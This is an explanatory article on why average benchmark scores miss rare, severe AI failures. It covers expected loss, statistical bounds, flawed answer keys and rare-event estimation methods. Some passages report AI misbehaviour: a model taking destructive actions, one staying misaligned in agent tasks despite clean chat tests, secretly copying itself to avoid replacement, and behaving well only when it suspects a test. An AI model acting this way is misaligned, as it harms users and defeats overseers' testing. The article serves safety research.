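# Average AI performance and rare, high-stakes failures

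## What an average score says about safety, and what it leaves out

An AI model can outperform most people who do the same job and still, once in many thousands of uses, fail in a way that causes serious harm. Its average-case performance is its mean score over a set of test tasks, usually weighted equally, and describes how it does on a typical task. Figures for how it does on the worst task are much harder to get. The difference between typical and worst-case performance matters more as the number of uses in deployment (real use after release) grows far beyond the number of test tasks.

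The Alignment Research Center points out in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* that developers typically train machine learning systems to maximise average-case performance, which can fail to control the probability of rare events that do significant harm. An assistant that rarely misbehaves gets nearly the same average score as one that never does.

### What a percentile rank measures

Model scores often come with a comparison to people. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) describe how to make one in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI systems with human cognitive abilities. Researchers give a large sample of people the same tasks as the system, with the same instructions, answer format and tools, then calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. Being at the 80th percentile of human practitioners means only that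 a model does better than four in five of them.

A percentile ranks a score against other test-takers' scores, so a model at the 80th percentile did not necessarily get 80% of the answers right. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that GPT-4, now several model generations old, earned 87 of 150 marks (58%) on a biology olympiad semifinal. That put it at or above the 99th percentile because the exam was hard for everyone. On the quantitative part of the GRE, a US graduate admissions test, it scored within seven points of the maximum but ranked at about the 80th percentile, because many other candidates also did very well.

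In competitive programming, a contestant can rank high by failing somewhat less often than other people who also fail a lot. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, tested models from early 2025 on contest problems and rated them against human contestants. DeepSeek R1 ranked at roughly the 82nd percentile, but on its first attempt it solved 56.3% of the easy problems, 9.9% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. Newer models are far stronger, but a percentile rank still doesn't measure how often a model fails.

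A model's percentile also depends on the people it is compared with. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Google DeepMind's earlier "Levels of AGI" scheme, as *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises it, uses skilled adults and sets its thresholds at their 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles. A model could read X-rays better than 80% of the general public but worse than nearly every radiologist. The comparison group matters even within one profession. If three in ten candidates fail a licensing exam, a score that beats 80% of everyone who sits it beats only about 71% of those who pass, the group that goes on to practise.

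A percentile rank doesn't show how serious the worst errors are, because it is based on a single score that combines all of a test-taker's answers. Two models could both rank at the 80th percentile even if one lost marks for clumsy formatting and the other for fatal drug doses. A human and a model with equal ranks may also fail on different kinds of problems. Zheng and colleagues found that human contestants performed more evenly across problem types than the models did, and that missed edge cases were a prominent failure in every model they examined. Contest problems are a narrow sample of human work, so this evidence is only suggestive, but edge cases are where one would expect rare failures to occur.

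Another consideration is reliability, which is how consistently a model succeeds over repeated and varied uses. Burnell and colleagues warn that a generative system can produce very different results when it repeats the same task, especially a complex one with several steps. They also argue that tests of general ability are no substitute for testing a system on the workflow it is meant for.

### From failure rate to expected loss

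To talk about harm one needs two more quantities. The failure rate is the share of uses in which a model fails in a stated way. The stating matters, because "gives a wrong answer" and "gives a wrong answer that kills a patient" have very different rates. Severity is how much harm one failure does. Multiply the probability of each kind of failure by its harm, add up the results, and the sum is the expected loss. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, from an engineering textbook, writes it as

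$$E(d) = \sum_{i} p_i \, d_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of failure scenario $i$ and $d_i$ is the damage it does.

Take two invented models. Model A fails on 2% of tasks and every failure costs 1 unit, so it loses 0.02 per task. Model B fails on only 1% of tasks. Ninety-nine in a hundred of its failures also cost 1, but the remaining one costs 10,000. Its expected loss per task is

$$0.01 \times (0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 10{,}000) \approx 1.01$$

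which is some fifty times Model A's. Over a million tasks the two compare as follows.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 98% | 99% |
| Failures | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Failures that cost 10,000 each | 0 | 100 |
| Total loss | 20,000 | 1,009,900 |
| Loss per task | 0.02 | 1.01 |

Any leaderboard would rank Model B first, but about 99% of its expected loss comes from failures on one task in ten thousand. The expected loss from such rare but severe failures is called tail risk. A test of 1,000 tasks would include none of these failures about 90% of the time.

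This result depends heavily on the invented numbers. If the harm from the severe failure were 101 instead of 10,000, the two models would tie, and at any lower value Model B would be the better choice. The mean score ranks models well when all failures do about the same harm, as in spelling correction. With the harm kept at 10,000, Model B would tie only if the severe failure happened on about one task in a million, a hundred times less often than in the example. The choice between the models therefore depends on a probability that an ordinary test cannot measure and on a level of harm that the test does not record.

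Expected loss is also limited because it is still an average. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, which draws heavily on nuclear safety, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) call the formula "risk is probability times consequence" misleading. They define risk as the full list of answers to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Multiplying probability by consequence can make a rare disaster equal to a frequent nuisance. For example, a third model that lost 1.01 on every task would have the same expected loss as Model B, but its users would notice the problem within an hour.

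Kaplan and Garrick prefer a risk curve, which plots, for each level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. Model A's curve is at 2% for a damage of 1 and drops to zero beyond it. Model B's is at 1% for a damage of 1, then stays at 0.01% for larger damages up to 10,000. The curves cross, so which model looks safer depends on how large a loss one is worried about. Kaplan and Garrick also address the objection that nobody can think of every scenario. They propose adding a category for scenarios not yet thought of, which is probably large for AI models, and arguing openly about what probability it deserves.

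Expected loss is still a reasonable measure for a company that can pay for each failure. Over a million tasks, Model B would produce about 100 severe failures, give or take ten or so if they occur independently, and the company needs to know little beyond the average. This is no longer true when nobody can pay for the harm. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that mean performance does not summarise what matters when harms are irreversible and a few extreme events can dominate the total. He adds that when a model passes 99.9% of a benchmark, a safety researcher learns more from the few cases it got wrong than from the score. He points to commercial aviation, where designers aim for a probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour. He does not propose the same number for AI, which lacks the accident statistics and well-defined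 failure modes to support one, but he argues that the evidence for a safety claim should get stronger as the possible failure gets worse.

An average score does seem to leave out how serious rare failures are, but this concern can lead people to treat every unexamined 0.1% failure rate as a hidden catastrophe. In most uses, those failures are presumably minor. Someone has to examine them and estimate, at least roughly, how much harm the worst would do. Calculating an expected loss is useful because it requires this.

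### Mistakes, harmful behaviour and misuse

So far "failure" has meant that a model did its task badly. In discussions of AI safety, people use the word for at least three different worries, and a single score is not enough to assess them all.

A hospital wants to know how often a model will make a severe mistake when a doctor uses it honestly. The developer also has to worry about rare harmful outputs or actions that the user never wanted, such as deleting a company's records while tidying a folder. A government may worry most about a model competently doing what a user asks when that user intends harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes similar distinctions. It puts malicious use in its own category and, under malfunctions, has separate chapters on reliability and loss of control. The categories match only loosely, since many harmful actions fall well short of loss of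 control.

When users mean no harm, higher average skill mostly reduces the harm from a model's mistakes. A model that is better at medicine gives fewer wrong answers, and patients are better off unless its remaining errors are much worse than the ones it no longer makes.

The effect of skill on harmful behaviour is less clear. Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do (its propensities), and their percentile ranks cover only ability. Developers test propensities separately, but good results do not mean that the rate of harmful behaviour is zero. Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5, the safety document that accompanies the model, that it behaved better in alignment tests than other developers' models but still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions.

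Skill also changes how much damage such an action can do. Anthropic described the earlier Claude Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model to date and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk, which the Institute for Security and Technology discusses in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Anthropic compared the model to a careful, seasoned mountaineering guide, who can put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people follow the good guide onto harder climbs. If one model misbehaves half as often as another but does ten times the harm each time, its expected loss is five times as high.

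When someone asks a model for help with an attack, a correct answer is more harmful than a wrong one. A benchmark that gives a point for finding a software flaw gives the same point whether the skill will later help the software's owner or a thief. A model can also gain a dangerous skill without being trained for it directly. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, and that its abilities there came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. The same general improvement makes a coding assistant more dependable for honest programmers. In a month of tests, the model found what Anthropic counted as "thousands" of high-severity vulnerabilities in operating systems, browsers and other code, though the company had not yet reported how many it had validated.

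Other evidence points the same way but does not settle how much harm follows. According to a press release for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, carried by the news agency AAP, an AI agent (a model that uses tools to take a series of actions) placed in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition in 2025, and underground marketplaces now sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attacker needs. In biology, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an international expert statement from April 2026 warning that AI's improving abilities in tasks such as pathogen design are lowering the expertise needed for misuse. The statement is expert judgement, which is weaker evidence than a measured effect on real people.

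Average skill is only one factor in the harm from misuse. A rough estimate multiplies the number of attempts, the chance that the model helps, the uplift (how much the model raises a person's chance of success) and the harm a success would cause. Skill mainly affects the uplift, and how much depends on what the offender lacked. Defenders benefit from the same skill. For example, participants in Anthropic's Glasswing programme can find and patch flaws in their own code before a model like Mythos Preview becomes widely available. Refusals reduce the chance that the model helps, so a model at the 80th percentile in virology would add nothing to the estimated harm if it refused every harmful request. Without those refusals, the harm it added would depend on how much its skill helped the person asking.

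## How benchmark scores hide rare failures

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, and developers usually report the average score. That average can hide rare failures, both for statistical reasons and because of how people build and score the test.

### Too few tests

Suppose a model passes all $n$ of its tests, and the tests are independent samples of the use it will get. If its true failure rate is $p$, it passes any one test with probability $1-p$ and all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run is the one at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

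$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

When a system passes every test, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about three divided by the number of tests, which statisticians call the rule of three. A thousand tests without a failure leave an upper bound of 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million uses. To bring the bound down to one in a million, a developer would need three million tests without a failure.

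The true rate could be far below the bound or even zero, but the bound is easy to misread as an estimate. The same problem arises in drug safety, where regulators want companies to apply the rule to side effects that nobody saw in the trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make some side effects look more common than they are.

The rule can also be too optimistic, because it assumes that the tests are independent. If a thousand prompts come from fifty templates, and the model tends to pass or fail all the prompts from a template together, the test is equivalent to about fifty independent prompts and the bound is nearer 6%. Running one prompt a thousand times measures only how often that prompt goes wrong. The rule also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only half, a thousand tests with no detected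 failures give a bound of 0.6%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero.

### Wrong answer keys

Graders also mark correct answers as wrong, usually because the answer key is wrong or the question makes no sense. By early 2025 the best models scored about 95% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and many researchers blamed the remaining 5% on faulty questions. They considered the benchmark "saturated" and moved on to harder ones.

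Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked whether that was right. They gave several leading models samples of questions from fifteen older benchmarks, and a person inspected every question where at least one model disagreed with the answer key. They corrected wrong answers in the key and discarded questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete, such as a problem that starts with ten market stalls and ends with twenty. They discarded 27 of 300 questions from SVAMP, another maths set, and corrected the answers to three others. They also discarded 352 of 600 questions about pictures.

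The researchers who blamed the questions for the models' apparent failures were partly right, since bad questions accounted for more than half of those failures on most of the fifteen benchmarks. But on most of the cleaned benchmarks, no model answered every question correctly. Most of the models failed a question in which somebody stirs coffee with a pen, "it" gets full of ink, and the model has to say whether "it" is the pen or the coffee.

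Some of these failures followed a pattern. When asked which of two events happened second, several models named the first one more than 85% of the time. If a benchmark has few questions like this, the error barely affects the score, but anyone who relied on the model to answer them would usually get a wrong answer.

These results are for models from January 2025, and current ones may well pass the same questions. The method misses a bad question if every model's answer matches the key, so the counts of bad questions are minimums. The cleaned benchmarks are also small, so a perfect score on the 274 GSM8K questions that Vendrow and colleagues kept would still be consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 1.1%.

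Later audits found similar problems in benchmarks with more at stake. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes a test of medical calculations in which one answer came from code that counted part of a coma score twice. Another question called for a correction meant for high blood sugar, though the patient's blood sugar was low. A model that sensibly declined to answer would have lost a mark. Physicians reviewed seven of the errors the audit identified and agreed with all seven, which is encouraging, though seven is a small sample.

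Mistakes also spread when people build new benchmarks out of old ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces some errors to source datasets that later benchmarks copied unchanged. It uses a statistical method from exam design to flag suspicious questions, and 81% of the flagged questions were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. According to *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), removing flawed tasks can change how models rank, including on well-known coding benchmarks.

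The number of errors an audit finds depends on who judges them. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports an audit of the test portion of HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose the better of two AI answers. One AI judge confirmed 191 errors among 8,552 pairs. At least two of three judges agreed on 118 of them, and all three agreed on 38.

Wrong labels make rare failures harder to study, because the obvious way to find these failures is to collect the cases that models get wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) finds that images selected this way have an unusually high share of wrong labels. AI judges can catch some of these errors, but they missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found, so a person still has to check each failure.

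### Equal weights for unequal errors

Even with a perfect answer key, a benchmark can still weight all errors equally, which put Model B first in the earlier example even though its errors did more damage. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them (79%) relied mainly or only on the share of responses that passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. These benchmarks were built specifically to measure harm, so ordinary ability benchmarks are unlikely to do better.

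Equal weighting also ignores how often each kind of request comes up. Yu and colleagues took refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and multiplied each model's failure rate by the share of such requests in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Their inputs for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, give these results:

| Type of request | Refusal rate in the test | Share of real requests | Implied failures per million requests |
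|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 81.1% | 0.05% | about 95 |
| Hate and toxicity | 68.2% | 0.14% | about 450 |
| Violence and extremism | 48.9% | 0.79% | about 4,000 |
| Sexual content | 50.0% | 5.93% | about 29,700 |

The model refused sexual and violent requests at nearly the same rate, but sexual requests would produce about seven times as many failures in use. Yu and colleagues offer the numbers as an illustration and warn that WildChat is not a representative sample.

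Weighting by frequency alone could make the problem worse, though. Questions about self-harm would barely affect the score, even though a single bad answer to one might lead to a death. A score that tracked harm would also need to weight severity, which is much harder to find data on.

Yu and colleagues try to estimate a platform's liability for copyright violations. They start with the rate at which a model reproduced protected text when users tried to trick it, then adjust for how rarely users try and how rarely a violation ends in court. For a platform with a thousand daily users, their estimate is around $10,000 a year.

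That figure is based on a typical court award of about $31,600, but the middle 95% or so of awards run from a few hundred dollars to nearly three million. If awards follow a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the mean award is about thirteen times the typical one, which would put the expected liability closer to $130,000. Yu and colleagues say they chose typical conditions on purpose, but their figure leaves out the few very large awards that would account for most of the expected loss.

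### Averages over different groups

A model can have a good average score and still fail badly on one kind of case, often because it has learned a shortcut. For example, a hypothetical model for detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays might learn to detect chest drains instead. Doctors insert these tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so many of the X-rays that show the condition also show a drain.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain, and a model detects 99% of those cases but only half of the 100 without one. Overall it finds 941 of the 1,000. That 94.1% detection rate seems good, but the model misses 50 of the 100 patients who haven't been treated yet. If the hospital used more drains, the score would rise without any improvement in the model.

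The usual remedy is to report results for each group separately and pay attention to the lowest score. This needs many more tests, because the rule of three applies to each group separately, as it does when drug companies look for side effects by age or sex. If a test of 1,000 cases includes 50 from some group and the model gets all 50 right, its failure rate in that group could still be 6%. Showing that the failure rate is below about 0.3% in each of 20 groups would take 20,000 tests with no failures.

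Testers also have to think of the right groups. Records usually include age and sex, but they may not show whether a patient has a chest drain, and nobody would look for that without suspecting the shortcut. Vendrow and colleagues found a similar problem in language models, which had trouble with the order of events, but they found it by reading failures and didn't have to guess the group in advance.

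Few safety benchmarks look for this. Yu and colleagues put only five of the 210 benchmarks in a category for problems that researchers elsewhere have documented well but safety testers tend to overlook. Their examples include harms that fall more heavily on vulnerable groups and the drop in performance when inputs differ from the training data.

### Tests unlike real use

The test cases discussed so far resemble real ones, but test cases often don't. Yu and colleagues found that 143 of the 210 benchmarks (68%) judge a model on a single exchange, and 186 use a fixed set of inputs. They also found that 170 use prompts written in advance to test only for harms that researchers already know and can describe. Only two had a design that could reveal something nobody had expected.

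More new benchmarks are testing agents and interaction. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026) compares benchmarks published in the first eight months of 2024 and of 2026. Even if up to 5% of the records in each year did not belong in the sample, the share that tested agents rose by at least 15 percentage points, and the share with some form of interaction rose by at least 14. The 68% figure therefore describes safety benchmarks overall better than it describes the newest ones.

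A test can also become less like real use after release. Once the questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then answer them correctly while failing on similar questions it has never seen. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, include this problem in BenchRisk, a scheme for scoring benchmarks. They reviewed 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways in which one could mislead somebody deciding whether to use a model, and 196 precautions. BenchRisk gives each problem a severity between 0 and 1 and assumes it is certain to occur until the benchmark's makers address it.

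For example, letting developers run a benchmark as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. Restricting access cuts the likelihood by 70%, so the remaining risk is 0.24 and the benchmark gets 0.56 points. McGregor and colleagues add up the points in five areas and convert each total to a scale from 0 to 100. For longevity, or how well a benchmark keeps its value over time, 20 of the 26 benchmarks scored 11 or less. None scored above 59 for comprehensiveness, and 16 had no safeguard against defining their task too broadly to cover it properly.

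BenchRisk's scores depend on judgement. When five of its authors scored the same benchmark separately, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 precautions. The highest-ranked benchmark, AILuminate, shares at least one author with BenchRisk, and BenchRisk's list of problems grew out of work on AILuminate's predecessor. McGregor and colleagues disclose both facts and acknowledge that the benchmarks they examined first may have an advantage. The very low longevity scores are more convincing than the ranking, because they mostly reflect academics publishing their test data. Keeping the data secret would improve longevity, but outsiders could then not check the answer key as Vendrow and colleagues did.

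Questionnaires are perhaps furthest from real use. A tester describes a situation and asks the model what it would do, often with a short list of options. In one example, the model is babysitting and must say whether it would expose the child to something lethal or keep the child safe. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that good answers are weak evidence of how the same model behaves as an agent.

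Their argument starts from the differences between answering a questionnaire and acting as an agent. A questionnaire might tell the model that it is about to be replaced and has the chance to copy itself in secret, then ask for a yes or no. An agent in that position would see office chat about lunch, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about tomorrow's upgrade, and nobody would point out that there was a decision to make. The agent could also take many small steps, each harmless on its own, and react to the result of each one.

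They add that models often change their answers when a tester rewords a question without changing its meaning. If a model answers yes when asked whether it would copy itself, and no when the question is reworded, at least one of those answers is a bad prediction of what it would do.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in conversation but carried them out as agents. In another experiment, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but left it misaligned in agent tasks. They call this evidence preliminary, which seems right, because neither result directly compares what a model said it would do with what it then did in the same situation. Questionnaires may also be more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. If a model says that it would copy itself, its developer has a reason to investigate,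 but a reassuring answer is weak evidence of safety.

### When an average is good enough

Averages are still useful despite these problems. Developers can easily rerun a fixed test on every new version of a model, and they can use it to compare models from different companies. Averages also often track real improvement. A model that goes from 60% to 90% on a varied set of maths problems has almost certainly become better at maths, even if the answer key contains a few errors. Yu and colleagues' adjustment for real-world frequency also doesn't change how models rank within each category.

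Using average scores to judge the risk of rare failures also requires assuming that serious errors fall roughly in proportion to ordinary ones. This is plausible when both have the same cause. If a model misreads numbers, for example, better reading should reduce both its harmless slips and its drug-dose errors. The average score is then a decent guide to the rate of serious errors, even though it can't measure that rate directly.

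The assumption fails when the serious errors have a separate cause, as in the chest drain example. A developer could halve the overall failure rate from 10% to 5% by fixing common mistakes without reducing a serious failure that occurs in one case in a thousand. Vendrow and colleagues argue that retiring benchmarks once models score about 95% makes this more likely, because developers then have little reason to work on the remaining errors. Drawing on earlier research, Yu and colleagues suggest that a rising score on a safety benchmark may also reflect greater general ability more than safer behaviour.

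Detecting a drop in a model's failure rate takes far more tests when failures are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 5%, at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 430 independent tests of each model being compared. Detecting a fall in serious failures from 0.1% to 0.05% takes about 47,000 tests of each.

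## Estimating failures too rare to appear in an ordinary test

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request a thousand times and then agree to it. Safety tests usually record only one or a few answers to each question. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much such tests miss. They gave five fairly small open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a refusal benchmark. They used no jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around safety training.

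Angell and colleagues first had each model answer each request once, choosing the most likely word at every step. They then randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request from each model, over three million per model in total, and had an automated judge score them.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
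| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer, so a request counts even if 9,999 of the answers to it were harmless. Some of the rise may come from the switch to randomly sampled answers rather than from the number of attempts.

Some of the safety rankings changed too. At first, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to no more requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but it did worse once each model had answered every request 1,000 times. Which model is safer can therefore depend on whether someone asks once or keeps asking until they get a harmful answer.

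The judge could also be responsible for part of the rise, because an error rate that hardly matters in an ordinary test can matter a lot when there are 10,000 answers to each question. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would show at least one "harmful" answer even for a model that never gave one. Olmo-3-7B's 17.9% suggests that the judge made such errors less often than that, at least on that model's answers.

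The 10,000 answers to each request give an estimate of its elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model produces a given unwanted output when it answers one fixed input afresh. Sampling on this scale takes a lot of compute, and even if none of the 10,000 answers contains the unwanted output, the rule of three only puts the probability below about 0.03%. Angell and colleagues wanted to estimate this probability with less compute.

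### Importance sampling

The method is importance sampling, which engineers and statisticians have long used for rare events. It samples from something that fails more often, then corrects the estimate to account for the substitution. Here, the samples come from a version of the same model, altered to give harmful answers more often but otherwise kept close to the original.

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). Multiplying these together gives the probability of a whole answer, so one can calculate how likely any answer was under the original model and under the altered one. The ratio of the two is the answer's weight. If the altered version produces some harmful answer 2,000 times as often as the original does, each appearance counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. For $k$ answers $x_1, \dots, x_k$ from the altered version, the estimated failure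 rate is

$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)} \, h(x_i)$$

where $p$ is the probability of an answer under the original model, $q$ is its probability under the altered version, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one.

Suppose the original model answers some request harmfully once in 10,000 tries on average. About 95% of the time, 500 plain samples will contain no harmful answers ($0.9999^{500} \approx 0.951$), and the tester will estimate a rate of zero. The rest of the time, they will usually contain one, which gives an estimate of 1 in 500, twenty times too high.

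Now suppose the altered version fails 20% of the time. Five hundred samples from it contain about 100 harmful answers. The version fails 2,000 times as often as the original, so these answers have an average weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, and the estimate is

$$\frac{100 \times 0.0005}{500} = 0.0001$$

which is the true rate. If every harmful answer had exactly this weight, the estimate would typically be off by about 9%. Plain sampling would need around 1.25 million answers to do as well.

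Angell and colleagues claim a much smaller saving. They report that importance sampling matches plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and that 500 answers are enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. When they measured how often two models flattered the user or made up facts, the method did at least as well as plain sampling at every sample size they tried.

Angell and colleagues could only check the estimates against 10,000 plain samples. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, that many samples contain one failure on average and none about 37% of the time. They acknowledge that their reference figures are noisy for the rarest failures, and they left out requests where the reference figure was zero. The evidence is therefore better for failures that occur about once in 1,000 samples than for the rarer ones the method is meant for.

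In practice the weights also vary, which can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose the original model can fail in two ways, each with a probability of 0.00005, and the altered version fails in the first way 20% of the time but in the second only once in 10,000 answers. About 95% of the time, 500 samples will contain only the first kind of failure, and the estimate will be half the true rate. When the second kind does appear, it has a weight of 0.5, and that single answer raises the estimate to about ten times the true rate. The method is unbiased, meaning that the average over many repetitions is correct, but a tester who runs it once will probably get an estimate that is too low, with nothing in the data to show it.

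Long answers make this worse because the weight is a product with one factor for every token. If the two versions differ by 2% on each token, always in the same direction, the weight is off by a factor of about 20,000 after 500 tokens. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem. It also points out that Angell and colleagues need examples of the failure to build and tune their altered version, and examples of a very rare failure may be as hard to find as its probability is to estimate.

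Yang and colleagues train their altered version on a substitute signal that doesn't require examples. They tested it on small models, using events whose true probability they could establish independently. For events rarer than one in ten million, in the setting that was easiest to verify, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the truth. Estimates that rough would still usually be enough to tell a one-in-a-billion failure from a one-in-a-million one. But most of these events are far simpler than a harmful answer, and a substitute signal for "gives dangerous medical advice" would presumably be harder to design.

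Even a perfect estimate applies only to the exact wording of the request. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to trick the model being tested. The paraphrases often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst paraphrase.

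The worst of 25 estimates will tend to be an overestimate, but Angell and colleagues also checked with plain sampling. For a subset of 100 requests, they sampled 100 answers to each prompt from Llama-3.1-8B. At least one answer was harmful for 11% of the original requests and for 61% of the worst paraphrases. An elicitation probability for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave when people ask for the same thing in their own words. Angell and colleagues then use their estimates and extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, to predict the worst case among requests they had not tested.

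### Concentrating tests on the inputs that fail

One can also apply importance sampling to the questions, as Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) did with school maths in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* ("five nines" is engineers' shorthand for 99.999% reliability). They turned nine GSM8K-style problems into templates and generated about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. Three models answered every version several times, and a model failed a version if the majority vote among its answers was wrong.

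The failures clustered around particular numbers. In a problem about coloured juggling balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort involved the fraction 2/7. On a template about sweetened coffee, 86% of the errors by Qwen2.5-Math-7B occurred when the recipe's ratio of sugar to water ended in 1. In those cases, the model tended to add an irrelevant conversion from cups to teaspoons. On another template, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had trouble whenever an area was 35, and repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

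If failures cluster like this, testing every version equally often wastes most of the effort. Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, an established technique for rare events, to find the clusters automatically. It works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of problems, at first with every name and number equally likely, and run the model on them.
2. Collect the problems that the model got wrong and calculate how often each name or number appears among them, weighting the failures as in importance sampling.
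3. Move the sampling probabilities part of the way towards those frequencies, so that the next batch has more problems like the ones that failed.
4. Repeat this several times (ten in these experiments), then blend in some of the original, even distribution and use the result to estimate the failure rate.

Suppose 2/7 appears in 2% of the original problems and the method raises this to 50%. If nothing else about the sampling changes, each failure with 2/7 counts as 0.02/0.5, or 0.04 of a failure. The blending in the last step prevents huge weights. If a tenth of the draws come from the original distribution, every problem is at least a tenth as likely as it was originally, so no weight can exceed 10.

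In the best case Kim and colleagues report, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than even sampling for an equally precise estimate. That result is for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single template, with a majority vote among 16 answers. With a vote among four answers on the same template, the method needed almost as many runs as even sampling. Most of the reported reductions are more than twofold, but a few are close to zero.

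Voting removes random errors and leaves the ones a model makes every time it is given a certain input, which are the errors that cluster. Kim and colleagues say their method may work less well without voting, and most chatbot users get one answer with no vote.

The experiment also showed differences between models that an ordinary benchmark would have missed. On one template, with each final answer chosen by a vote among 16, all three models were more than 99.9% accurate, but their estimated failures per million problems were 254 for gpt-oss-20b, 328 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 614 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A test of 1,000 problems would most likely have shown no failures, or perhaps one, for each model. These rates are closer to three nines (99.9%) than to five (99.999%), so the experiment is better evidence about moderately rare failures than about the extreme reliability in the paper's title.

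School maths is also unusually convenient to test, because the template provides a complete list of inputs and a program can calculate the right answer to each. Questions from real patients come with no such list and no program to calculate the answers. Where people can write such templates, the method gives developers something useful as well as the estimate: the learned probabilities point to the inputs that cause failures, and developers can then try to fix those failures.

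### Estimating risk from inside the network

The cross-entropy method never moves from its starting point if none of its batches contains a failure. The Alignment Research Center has proposed the more ambitious approach of estimating the probability of a catastrophe without finding any input that causes one.

Its example is an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest something like a doomsday device. Developers would usually ask a red team (testers who act as adversaries) to search for inputs that lead to such a suggestion, and then train the model not to respond that way. The centre says this might not be enough because there are too many possible inputs to search thoroughly, and users may try things the red team did not think of or put more resources into the search. A capable model with harmful aims could also behave well whenever it suspected a test.

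In the last case, the red team might see nothing wrong, but the model would presumably misjudge its situation in a very small fraction of tests. An estimate sensitive enough to detect those errors would distinguish the model from a harmless one. The estimate could be rough, because the centre expects a model that sometimes chooses to cause a catastrophe to cause one far more often than a harmless model would by accident.

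It is sometimes easy to estimate the probability of an event without ever seeing it happen. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into a string of 256 bits that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces one particular string, but if we treat the output as random, the probability that a random input produces it is 1 in $2^{256}$. Importance sampling would fail here because it depends on finding such an input.

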